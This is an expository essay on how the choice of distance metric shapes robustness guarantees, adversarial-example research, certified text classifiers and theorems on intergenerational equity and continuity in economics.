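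The same argument works for a loss of any shape that stays between 0 and 1000. The noise bands around two nominal levels 0.01 m apart share nine tenths of their width. The remaining tenth of the probability can change the expected loss by at most 100, which is again 10,000 per metre. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, give the general theorem, which they credit to Lee and colleagues. Any function with values from 0 to 1, averaged over uniform noise of width w in each coordinate, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/w when distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences.

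The noise removes the jump only if it is spread over a continuous range. If a coin toss put the water 0.05 m above or below its nominal level, the single jump of 1000 would become two jumps of 500. For a single threshold, the Lipschitz constant is the loss times the highest probability density of the noise, so a loss of 1000 and noise spread evenly over 1 mm give a constant of a million per metre.

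Whether smoothing is a fair reply depends on where the noise is. If waves push the water up and down by 5 cm, a nominal level of 9.98 m carries a 30% chance of overflow, and the smoothed curve is the correct expected utility for each nominal level. Each outcome is then a nominal level that stands for a small lottery. But if the forecast is already of the highest point the water will reach, smoothing counts the waves twice. And if the noise is only in the gauge, the dam still overflows at exactly 10 m. A forecast of 9.999 m when the true level is 10 m is then wrong by 1000, but under the smoothed curve the error is only 10. The smoothed utility differs from the owner's by as much as 500 near the threshold.

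Engineers use the same trick on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. In randomized smoothing, they run the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and take a vote. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that with Gaussian noise, the smoothed classifier's Lipschitz constant, for a suitably rescaled score, depends only on the noise level, however erratic the original classifier. This is legitimate because engineers can choose to deploy the smoothed classifier, whereas an analyst can't choose what a flood costs.

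An agent's own behaviour can also create a threshold. In an example from *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021), an agent takes one action in states below 0 and another in states at or above 0, so its expected future reward jumps at 0. A dam operator who opens the emergency gates when the gauge reaches 9.5 m adds a jump in utility at that level if opening them is costly.

Researchers sometimes rule such jumps out by assumption. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance between two reward functions that averages over situations. When situations vary continuously, one can alter the reward at isolated points by any amount without changing the average, even though an agent that seeks out those points may do arbitrarily badly. The proof that a small distance limits how badly an agent can do therefore assumes Lipschitz rewards. That is reasonable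 if the reward has no jumps at the scale of interest, but this has to be checked for each metric, and it is not true of the dam.

### Pixels

Brau and colleagues point out that no classifier with more than one possible answer can be Lipschitz in the strict sense, because its label changes abruptly at the boundary between classes. Engineers therefore control the scores that determine the label. If they know how fast the scores can change, they can use the top score's lead over the runner-up to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which the label cannot change. For one small photograph, the lead in an ordinary network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

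Such a radius needs a distance between images, and Brau and colleagues write that robustness means "committing to what 'small' means". The usual distances treat an image as a list of pixel values and measure the largest change to any pixel, the number of changed pixels, or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Adversarial examples made this choice important. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes them as inputs, such as a picture of a panda, changed so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the network gives it a different label. The obvious remedy is to train the network to ignore small pixel changes, which assumes that such changes never alter a person's judgement.

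Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, described a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It ignores most small pixel changes, so it scores very well on robustness. But two images that a person reads as a one and a four can become identical after rounding, and the classifier must then give both the same label.

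The same five researchers ran a fuller study, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They took 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and tried to turn each into a different digit within a limit on pixel changes. Their algorithm looked for the most similar training image of another digit, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it. One author also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

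| Limit on the change (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Made by | Changed people's label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (median 25) | Algorithm | 55% |
| No pixel changed by more than 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| No pixel changed by more than 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| No pixel changed by more than 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| No pixel changed by more than 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

People were reliable on the unaltered digits, with all of them agreeing on 98 out of 100.

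Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that was proven to keep giving the correct original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it only covered keeping the original label, which people no longer thought was right for many of these images.

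Robustness training made this problem worse. On the algorithm's successful alterations at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks built to be robust agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Some of the five were designed for smaller changes or another pixel distance, but agreement with people also fell as networks were trained against larger changes. Somebody looking for failures made the digits by hand, so they show that such images exist within the limit, but not how often one would turn up by chance. MNIST is also a very simple collection, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only vision task on which networks had become robust to sizeable changes.

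For ordinary photographs, they gave pairs of changes with the same Euclidean length. One change replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while the other adds invisible random noise. A network that ignores every change of that length will call the pineapple a goldfinch, but one that reacts to the pineapple may also react to the noise. This is the same problem as in the kitchen example, except that here the distances are equal.

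Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as labelling every image correctly. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, one can label any new image by copying the label of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone who can label every image correctly can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

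However, the value-loss bound doesn't require alignment, only that images that matter differently are far enough apart. The metric that puts all distinct images 1 apart meets this requirement without any information about digits. But it treats adding a single faint speck as the largest possible change, so it can't certify anything of interest. A useful metric also has to put images that differ only in harmless ways close together, and building one requires knowing which changes are harmless.

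### What counts as a small change now

Much work from 2025 and 2026 still uses pixel limits and then checks them in some other way. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) lets each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range, then compares the result with everyday image operations. The comparison uses LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's internal activity. The altered images average 0.067 from the originals, compared with 0.006 for resaving an image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper calls its changes small but does not claim they are invisible.

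Others set the limits by asking people. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at altered images and decided by majority vote to treat changes of at most 16/255 to any pixel as imperceptible. Yet Tramèr and colleagues cite a demonstration that a patterned change of the same size can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print. The visibility of a 16/255 change also depends on the method used to make it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which ten people saw 40 images altered by four methods, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from two others. Every image was altered, so these figures rank the methods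 and don't give detection rates, but they show that changes within the same pixel limit can look very different.

The total amount of change has the same weakness. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) holds the sum of all pixel changes fixed and compares images with and without a cap on the change to each pixel. The capped images are closer to the originals under two learned perceptual distances, though the paper notes that this doesn't directly show that people would notice the changes less.

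Some researchers limit changes in meaning instead of changes in pixels. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes of colour, style, texture and background, and certifies how far such a change can go before the label switches. It acknowledges that no standard numerical ground truth exists for such changes. *StyleAT* (2026) studies edits to the style of faces and checks its limits with 181 people, who judged whether two pictures showed the same person. Their accuracy fell smoothly as the edits grew stronger. This confirms that the edit-strength setting controls how much a face changes, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff for a "small" change.

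*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses class labels to measure the size of a change to an image. It takes up to 50 training images from every other class and calculates how far the change moves the original image towards each one, as a fraction of half the distance between them. The largest fraction is the size of the change, so a size above 1 means the change has moved the image more than halfway towards an image from another class. The measure depends on the starting image and the direction of the change, so it isn't a metric.

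They tested their measure on ImageNet photographs with 150 harmless distortions, such as noise, blur and compression at five levels of severity. For harmful changes they used the difference between two photographs with different labels. No limit on the largest pixel change excluded the harmful changes without also excluding many harmless ones. Their measure separated most of them, and so did DreamSim, a distance trained on human judgements of similarity. This was a fairly easy test, because turning one whole photograph into another is a drastic change. Painting a small pineapple over a goldfinch might not go halfway towards any training photograph, and the measure could then count it as small. In an idealised version of the measure, no change of size below 1 can alter the true label, but that version uses the true label of every possible image, which is what the classifier is supposed to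 learn.

### Strings

Texts have a natural distance too. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Deleting the decimal point turns "1.0 mg" into "10 mg", a distance of 1, but makes the dose ten times larger. The distance from "1.0 mg" to "1 mg" is 2, although the dose is the same.

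People do confuse these strings. ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024), drawn from reports of medication errors in the United States, warns that a reader who misses the decimal point will read "1.0 mg" as 10 mg and ".5 mg" as 5 mg. It also lists confusion between "MSO4" (morphine sulfate) and "MgSO4" (magnesium sulfate), which are one letter apart. Replacing "MSO4" with "morphine sulfate" takes many edits but doesn't change the drug.

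Levenshtein distance is a good measure of how easily a typist could turn one string into another by mistake, and attackers who want their edits to go unnoticed use it for a similar reason. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) certifies that a text classifier's label will stay the same under any change of up to a given number of characters. That makes sense for a program that sorts film reviews into good and bad. But a program might instead sort prescriptions into safe and dangerous, for a drug that is safe at 1 mg and dangerous at 10 mg. If it correctly labels "1.0 mg" safe and has a certificate for one edit there, it must also label "10 mg" safe, because deleting the decimal point is a single edit.

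Comparing the doses as numbers would fix this example, but a tenfold overdose can be harmless with one drug and fatal with another, so the distance between two doses would have to depend on the drug. Even the importance of the difference between "1" and "1.0" depends on where it appears. The *Official "Do Not Use" List* for medical documents bans the extra zero in medication orders, where it only adds risk, but allows it in laboratory results where it is needed to show how precise a measurement is.

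## Can a choice of what counts as close settle an ethical question?

In the kitchen example, a badly chosen metric made the guarantee useless but did not change the owner's preferences. The consequences can be worse when each outcome is an endless series of generations. Economists have shown that some notions of closeness, combined with a continuity requirement that looks purely technical, rule out treating all generations equally.

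### Three requirements on a ranking

A stream assigns a welfare level to each generation in an infinite sequence. Suppose every level lies between 0 and 1, and a planner has to rank all possible streams. Under Anonymity, swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse. Repeated swaps can produce any reordering of the welfare levels of finitely many generations, so a planner who accepts Anonymity must be indifferent to all such reorderings. Under Pareto, a stream becomes better whenever at least one generation gains and none loses.

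Continuity requires that if a sequence of streams gets ever closer to some limit, and every stream in the sequence is no better than a fixed stream y, then the limit is no better than y either. The same must hold with "no worse" in place of "no better". *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024) gives the usual reason for this requirement, that streams that hardly differ should have similar welfare. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) describes continuity as robustness, since slightly perturbing two streams shouldn't change which one is better.

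All this depends on what "closer" means. The product metric adds up half of the first generation's welfare gap, a quarter of the second's, an eighth of the third's and so on. The sup metric is the largest gap in any generation. The bounded ℓ1 metric adds up all the gaps with equal weight but caps the total at 1. Mackey closeness uses many measurements, one for each list of weights that shrink towards zero. Each measurement is the largest weighted gap, and a sequence converges in the Mackey sense if every measurement goes to zero.

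The table gives distances from the zero stream, in which every generation has welfare 0.

| Stream | Product | Mackey, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | Sup | Bounded ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for generation n, 0 for the rest | 1/2ⁿ | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| 1/N for each of the first N generations, then 0 | just under 1/N | 1/N | 1/N | 1 |
| A small amount ε for every generation, forever | ε | ε | ε | 1 |

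If welfare stays between 0 and 1, the same sequences converge under the product metric and Mackey closeness. Late generations have tiny weights and their welfare gaps never exceed 1, so only finitely many generations matter.

### Why fairness fails under some metrics

The first row of the table alone shows a conflict under the product metric. Anonymity implies that giving 1 to generation 1000 and nothing to anyone else is exactly as good as giving the 1 to the first generation instead. As the generation that receives 1 moves further into the future, the stream approaches the zero stream. Continuity then implies that the zero stream is no worse than the one in which the first generation has 1, but Pareto implies that it is worse, so no ranking can meet all three requirements.

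This argument fails under the sup metric, because the unit stays at distance 1 no matter how late it arrives. Diamond (1965) examined both kinds of closeness in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, and economists credit him with the theorem that the three requirements conflict under the sup metric too.

Estevan and colleagues use a construction that shows why. Suppose the first generation has welfare 0, and a later run of 101 generations has welfare 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Reshuffling these 102 levels can raise the first generation to 1 while each generation in the run that had more than 0 drops by 0.01. By Anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. A free gift would instead raise the first generation to 1 without lowering anyone else. The reshuffled stream differs from the free gift by 0.01 in each of 100 generations, so the sup distance between them is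 0.01.

If the original stream contains a run with steps of size 1/n for every n, the planner can reshuffle along longer and longer runs and bring the sup distance between the reshuffled stream and the stream with the free gift arbitrarily close to zero. Every reshuffled stream is exactly as good as the original, so continuity implies that the stream with the gift is no better than the original. This contradicts Pareto, which ranks it higher. The contradiction does not require the planner to be able to compare every pair of streams, so it also holds for incomplete rankings.

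In the example, the sup metric bears on whether small losses spread over many generations still count. The total loss is 1 whether a hundred generations lose 0.01 each or a thousand lose 0.001 each. As the loss is spread over more generations, each share shrinks toward zero, so under the sup metric the streams converge to one in which the first generation gains and nobody loses. Euclidean distance has the same problem. The stream is 0.1 from that limit when the losses are 0.01 each, and 0.01 from it when they are 0.0001 each.

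Estevan and colleagues list two attempts to get around the theorem by weakening Pareto. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel required one stream to rank above another only when every generation gains. Toyotaka Sakai replaced Pareto with a preference for balanced streams over lopsided ones. Both found that the conflict with Anonymity and sup continuity remains for streams with no upper limit on welfare.

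### A metric that leaves room for fairness

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that there is a complete ranking that treats all generations equally, respects Pareto and is continuous in the bounded ℓ1 metric. Under that metric, the reshuffled stream is at distance 1 from the free gift however long the run is, because the small losses always add up to 1. The reshuffled streams therefore do not converge to the free gift as the run gets longer, so continuity has no bearing on the case.

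One such ranking sorts the streams into classes, with two streams in the same class if the gaps between them have a finite total. Within a class, x ranks above y if the sum of the differences x₁ − y₁, x₂ − y₂ and so on is positive. Reshuffling finitely many generations leaves a stream in its class and doesn't change this sum, so Anonymity holds. Between classes, x ranks above y if the amounts by which x falls short of y have a finite total. Pareto then holds both within and between classes.

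This leaves some classes unranked, such as those of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, since each falls short of the other by an infinite total. A standard theorem guarantees that some complete order fills these gaps consistently, but it doesn't describe one. The resulting order is continuous because two streams less than 1 apart in the bounded ℓ1 metric are always in the same class, and within a class the sum changes by no more than the distance.

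In a sentence that Andrade and colleagues quote, Svensson says that a continuity assumption is often just mathematics when there are finitely many dimensions, but here it "also reflects a value judgement". That judgement is the demand that rankings be continuous under a particular metric. A planner could accept the sup metric as a good measure of how much two streams differ, reject continuity, and keep both Anonymity and Pareto. Similarly, a metric limits how much can be at stake between two outcomes only after somebody has fixed a unit.

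Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra showed in 2008 that, for a class of metrics that includes all those above, some ranking satisfies Anonymity, Pareto and continuity if and only if the unit simplex is at least some fixed positive distance from the zero stream. The unit simplex is the set of streams whose welfare levels add up to 1. The sup and product metrics fail this condition, as the second row of the table shows, because spreading one unit over N generations brings a stream within 1/N of zero. The bounded ℓ1 metric meets it because every stream in the simplex is at distance 1 from zero.

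The proof is short for metrics that depend only on the size of each generation's gap and never fall when a gap grows.

Suppose first that some simplex streams come arbitrarily close to zero. Take one that gives amounts s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on to various generations, and build a run in which those generations have welfare s₁, s₁ + s₂, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ and so on. Reshuffle as before, so that the first generation gets the top level and every other generation in the run drops one step. Each loses exactly its own share of the simplex stream. The distance from the reshuffled stream to the free gift is therefore the distance from the simplex stream to zero, which can be made as small as anyone likes, and the contradiction returns. (To keep runs from overlapping, one trims each simplex stream to finitely many late generations with a total of one half.)

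Now suppose every simplex stream is at least δ from zero. Take two streams whose gaps add up to at least 1/m, where m is a whole number. If we cut any gap larger than 1/m down to 1/m and multiply all the gaps by m, they add up to at least 1 and none exceeds 1. A stream with these gaps as its welfare levels is therefore at least δ from zero. We can reach it from zero in m equal steps, so by the triangle inequality each step has a length of at least δ/m, and the two original streams are at least that far apart. Streams can therefore approach each other only if the sum of their gaps goes to zero, which is convergence in the bounded ℓ1 metric. The ranking by classes is continuous under that metric.

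### What the fairer metric still leaves open, and what it excludes

The theorem shows that some fair ranking is continuous, but not all fair rankings are. Estevan and colleagues show this with a ranking based on basic needs. Suppose a planner's first priority is to have as few generations as possible below a welfare of 0.5, and every generation from the third onwards has welfare 1. The planner prefers giving the first two generations 0.5 and 0 to giving them 0.499 each, because only one generation is then below the threshold instead of two. The same is true if 0.499 becomes 0.4999 or 0.49999. But in the limit both generations have 0.5, which is better than 0.5 and 0 by Pareto. The ranking jumps under every metric discussed so far, much as the dam's losses jump at 10 m, yet it can satisfy both Anonymity and Pareto.

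The next table compares four rankings of streams with welfare between 0 and 1.

| Ranking | Anonymity | Pareto | Continuous under product | Under sup | Under bounded ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total, with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest welfare of any generation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of differences within classes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
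| Fewest generations below 0.5 first | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Fewer sequences converge under the sup metric than under the product metric, and fewer still under bounded ℓ1, so more rankings count as continuous at each step. None of the three metrics excludes discounting. Andrade and colleagues read the sup metric as a form of patience, because a late unit counts for as much distance as an early one. But they add in a footnote that the ordinary discounted total is continuous under it.

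The bounded ℓ1 metric also doesn't single out one fair ranking. If we replace each welfare level w with log(1 + w) before taking differences and sums within classes, all three requirements still hold. The plain sum ranks two generations at 0 and 1 equal to the same two at 0.5 each. With logarithms the sums are 0.69 and 0.81, so the equal pair ranks higher. The metric therefore doesn't settle whether the worse-off deserve priority.

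The bounded ℓ1 metric also has a drawback, shown in the last row of the first table. A change of one millionth that lasts forever is at distance 1, the maximum. If a planner's estimate of each generation's welfare may be off by 0.001, without end, continuity under bounded ℓ1 gives no protection against the errors. Diamond's theorem implies that no ranking that satisfies Anonymity and Pareto is safe from errors that are small in every generation. Robustness is therefore an awkward argument for continuity, because robustness to measurement error requires something like the sup metric, which has to be given up to satisfy both fairness and Pareto.

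One could also start from the ranking and construct closeness to suit it. Estevan and colleagues prove that a ranking is continuous exactly when the notion of closeness is at least as fine as one generated by the ranking itself. They then turn any ranking into a quasimetric. If y is at least as good as x, the distance from x to y is half their ordinary distance, and otherwise it is half the ordinary distance plus 1/2. If two streams are 0.2 apart and one is better, the distance to the better one is 0.1 and the distance back is 0.6. A sequence can then converge to a stream only if its members are eventually at least as good as that stream, so a limit can't be better than y when every member of the sequence is no better than y. This secures half of continuity for any ranking, including the basic-needs one and those that ignore everyone after the first generation, so a planner who chose closeness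 this way would learn nothing about ethics from it.

### Closeness that forces impatience

A definition of closeness influences ethics most when it is coarse. According to Raut's *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces* (1986), Tjalling Koopmans first showed that the definition of closeness on infinite streams restricts how an agent with continuous preferences can behave, and Diamond then proved that under the product topology, any such agent who prefers more to less is eventually impatient.

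Brown and Lewis (1978), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, asked which notions of closeness imply that every agent with continuous preferences is impatient. They call an agent weakly myopic if, whenever the agent prefers x to y, that preference still holds after a constant bonus is added to y, provided the bonus starts far enough in the future. An agent is strongly myopic if the same is true when the bonus is any bounded stream. The two definitions are equivalent for agents who prefer more to less. As Raut restates their theorem, Mackey closeness is the finest kind under which every continuous preference is strongly myopic. The theorem covers notions of closeness that come from measures of a stream's size and that keep distinct streams apart.

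If the size of a bonus shrinks to zero as its start is delayed, then adding a late enough bonus to y gives a stream as close to y as one likes. By continuity, an agent who strictly prefers x to y must still prefer x after that bonus is added to y. If late bonuses don't shrink to zero under one of the measures of size, an agent who ranks streams by that measure has continuous preferences without being myopic. For example, under the sup metric, an agent can rank streams by the highest welfare in any generation. That agent values a bonus of 1 that begins in the millionth generation as much as one that begins now.

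Andrade and colleagues found the corresponding result for product closeness. They call an agent eventually blind if a strict preference survives even when the bonus grows as it moves later. Product closeness is the finest closeness of this kind under which every continuous preference is eventually blind. It differs from Mackey closeness only when welfare has no upper limit. Consider streams that give nothing to the first k generations and 2ᵏ to every later one. With k = 10, each generation from the eleventh on gets 1024. A discounted total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is exactly 1 for every k. But as k grows, each generation's welfare eventually becomes and stays 0, so the streams approach the zero stream under product closeness. Since the zero stream's total is 0, the discounted total isn't continuous under product closeness. The streams don't approach the zero stream under Mackey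 closeness, because with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest weighted gap between them is 1024/11, or about 93, at k = 10 and keeps growing.

"Blind" is a strong word for this, because an eventually blind agent can still care about every generation. Andrade and colleagues give the example of an agent who replaces each amount x by x/(1 + |x|), which never exceeds 1, and then takes the same discounted total. This agent always prefers more for generation 1000 if nothing else changes. For each strict preference there is a date after which no compensation can overturn it, but the date depends on how strong the preference is. Andrade and colleagues use "N-blind" for the more extreme case of an agent who ignores everything after a fixed date N. Eventual blindness also doesn't imply continuity. An agent who decides every comparison by the earliest generation in which two streams differ is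 eventually blind, but that ranking isn't continuous even under the sup metric.

Closeness can also be biased towards the distant future. Orrillo and Rosas Bazán (2014), in *Hyperopic Strict Topologies on l∞*, measure the gap between two streams by a weighted average over all generations from N onwards, and then let N go to infinity. A stream that gives 1 to the first million generations and 0 to the rest is then at distance 0 from the zero stream, while one that gives 0 to the first million and 1 to the rest is at distance 1. Any continuous ranking must be indifferent between the first stream and the zero stream, so no continuous ranking satisfies Pareto. *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* (2018) shows that there is a largest notion of closeness under which every continuous preference depends only on the long run.

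Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, concludes that there is "no natural topology" on infinite welfare streams, and that what continuity requires can be manipulated through the choice of topology, which determines what counts as close. Effectiveness favours the product topology. If every continuous linear valuation should be a weighted sum whose weights have a finite total, the largest suitable topology is the strict one, which on these streams is the same as the Mackey topology. The product and strict topologies are both myopic and conflict with equity, so a planner who wants equity is led to the sup metric. By Diamond's theorem, this planner must then give up Pareto, for example by ranking streams by their lowest welfare.

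Economists have often chosen a notion of closeness for reasons unrelated to future generations. Andrade and colleagues note that product closeness makes an agent's set of affordable plans compact, which guarantees that a continuous preference has a best plan among them. Economists use Mackey closeness to prove that markets have an equilibrium. Raut extends Aloisio Araujo's result that an equilibrium can fail to exist under any finer notion of closeness.

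The failure can occur with only two traders. One cares only about the infinitely distant future, and the other values every period, with weights that have a finite total. Whatever division anyone proposes, the first trader can hand over everything from the early periods without becoming worse off, and the second gains. The bargaining settles only when the first trader has nothing left, but that trader would have done better not to trade. The example is a good reason to assume impatience when modelling markets, but not for a planner to adopt it as a principle. A planner who borrows the economists' continuity assumption adopts it anyway.

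### Finitely many generations

With a finite number of generations, the conflict disappears. For 100 generations, the sum of the gaps between two streams is at least the largest gap and at most 100 times the largest gap. A sequence of streams that converges when distance is measured by the sum therefore also converges when it is measured by the largest gap, and vice versa. The same holds for any two distances that come from norms. Ranking streams by total welfare satisfies Anonymity, Pareto and continuity under all such distances.

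The Lipschitz constant still depends on the metric. For 100 generations, total welfare has a constant of 1 if distance is the plain sum of the gaps, 100 under the sup metric, and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, under the product metric, where a one-unit change in the hundredth generation's welfare counts as almost no distance. Under the sup metric, the constant for a total with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on stays below 10 for any number of generations. If a forecast gets every generation's welfare right to within 0.01, the value-loss bound under the sup metric limits the error in this discounted total to 0.1. For the undiscounted total, the limit is 1 with 100 generations and 100 with 10,000, so the guarantee for a planner who weights everyone equally weakens with every generation added to the forecast.

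## Could any metric on outcomes be value-neutral?

Every metric so far has suited some agents better than others. The hazard distance between kitchens worked for the owner and failed the blind cook, and the sup metric on welfare streams gave much better guarantees to planners who discount the future than to those who don't. So it is natural to look for a metric that favours nobody. People who ask for one could mean at least four things:

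- Invariant: the metric stays the same however someone relabels the outcomes.
- Preference-free: one can define the metric without mentioning what anyone wants.
- Even-handed: the metric protects every candidate utility equally well.
- Agreed: all the parties accept it.

A metric can be preference-free without being one the agent should accept. Anyone with a tape measure can measure the physical distance between two kitchens without asking about preferences, so that distance is preference-free. But it gave the owner a Lipschitz constant of 1000, and the owner would be foolish to agree to it.

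### Relabelling

Suppose a metric d is invariant, so that d(x, y) never changes when someone permutes the outcomes. Take any pair of distinct outcomes x and y, and any other such pair z and w. Some permutation sends x to z and y to w, and at most two swaps are enough to build it. Since the permutation changes no distance, d(x, y) = d(z, w). The pairs were arbitrary, so all distinct outcomes are the same distance apart, and we can call that distance 1. This is the discrete metric. (Among pseudometrics, setting every distance to zero also works, but it protects only agents who are indifferent to everything.)

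Under the discrete metric, moving probability costs the same wherever it goes, so only the amount moved matters. Whatever probability two forecasts p and q both put on an outcome can stay where it is, and the rest has to move:

W₁(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It also equals the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any event. For the walker's forecasts, with rain at 0.60 and 0.55, it is 0.05.

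Under the discrete metric, the Lipschitz constant of a utility is its range, the highest value minus the lowest. The metric therefore gives a finite bound for every utility of bounded range, including the dam owner's, which had no finite constant when distance was measured in metres. The bound can also be tighter than before. For the walker with utilities 8, 4 and 2, the range is 6 and the bound is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, which equals the true change, while the earlier metric gave 0.4. Only unbounded utilities have no finite bound. If a forecast misses a 1/n chance of winning n dollars, the total variation distance is 1/n, but someone who values every dollar equally has misjudged the gamble by one dollar, however large n is.

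If we rescale every agent's utility to run from 0 to 1, each has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the discrete metric, so that metric is also even-handed. With finitely many outcomes, the only even-handed metrics are the discrete metric and its multiples. Let r be the smallest distance between two distinct outcomes, and let a be one of the outcomes in such a pair. The utility that is 1 at a and 0 elsewhere has constant 1/r. For any two outcomes x and y, take the utility that is 1 at x, 0 at y and ½ everywhere else. The gaps of ½ contribute at most 1/(2r), so its constant can equal 1/r only if d(x, y) = r. All distances must therefore be equal if the metric is even-handed.

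### What the discrete metric costs

Under the discrete metric, a forecast of 20.0 degrees is completely wrong when the truth is 20.1. Suppose a grower loses 2 units of utility for each degree of error, over a range of 50 degrees. The value-loss bound for this forecast is 0.2 when distance is measured in degrees, which is the true loss, but 100 under the discrete metric, which is the most the grower could lose.

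The bound is less loose when both forecasts are spread out than when a model predicts exact values. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 degree, centred on 20.0 and 20.1, overlap so much that their total variation distance is about 0.04. The bound is then 4, which is still twenty times too large.

Requiring invariance under every relabelling may be too strict. The fact that 20.1 lies between 20.0 and 21 concerns temperature, not anyone's values, so perhaps a neutral metric only has to behave consistently under relabellings that respect this structure. Suppose shifting or flipping the scale leaves all distances unchanged, changing the unit multiplies them all by the same factor, and distances never shrink as the gap grows. Then the metric must be a multiple of |x − y|ᵃ, for some a from 0 to 1. With a = 1 this is ordinary distance in degrees, and with a = 0 it is the discrete metric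 again. Values of a in between protect utilities that ordinary distance doesn't, such as one that falls with the square root of the distance from an ideal temperature. Nothing about temperature determines which a to use. For a quantity like money, somebody first has to decide whether equal steps are equal sums or equal percentages.

Even the discrete metric is neutral only relative to a list of outcomes. Suppose the forecast is 20.0 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 20.1. Under the discrete metric, the forecast is perfect if the weather service records whole degrees, because the two temperatures are then the same outcome, but completely wrong if it records tenths. Relabelling only permutes the outcomes on a given list, so the relabelling proof doesn't determine which list to use.

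Splitting outcomes more finely can raise the total variation distance but never lower it. Suppose a forecast is exactly right about whether the walker gets wet, but predicts 412 leaves on the path when there are 413. If outcomes include leaf counts, the forecast is at distance 1 from the truth, which is the maximum. The finest division that physics allows doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but it puts practically every model at about that distance. Merging the outcomes that no agent would ever care to tell apart gives a usable list, but requires knowing what agents care about.

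### Counting properties

Satosi Watanabe showed that measuring the similarity of outcomes by counting the properties they share leads back to the discrete metric. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* breaks the argument into three premises: any two different things satisfy the same number of possible predicates, each possible predicate corresponds to a property, and resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. It follows that an ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as one swan resembles another, which is why Watanabe called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling.

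In a finite collection, we can count the properties two things share by treating membership in each set of things as a property. With n things, a set that contains both x and y can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so any two different things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. For the kitchens (A safe, B with the gas on, C rearranged), A and B share two properties, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. A and C also share two, and every pair differs on four. The relabelling proof already implied this, because a count over all sets doesn't single out any kitchen, so relabelling the kitchens can't change it.

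The argument works with three kitchens, so it doesn't require infinitely many properties. Blumson points out that most discussions focus on the infinite case, which makes the result seem to depend on infinity.

The way out that Blumson favours is to give the properties different weights. Three properties are enough to recover both of the earlier kitchen metrics, if the distance between two kitchens is the total weight of the properties on which they differ:

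| Property | Weight for physical distance | Weight for hazard distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gas on | 0.05 | 99 |
| Furniture moved | 9.95 | 0 |
| Exactly as the owner left it | 0.05 | 1 |

The physical distance from A to B is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, and the hazard distance is 99 + 1 = 100, as before. Every metric on three outcomes can be decomposed in this way. The two columns describe the same kitchens with the same properties and differ only in their weights.

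Goodman (2020) argues in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French edition of his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", that the importance of a property shifts with context and interests. Weights based on importance therefore shift too. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where they are going and who owns them, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them.

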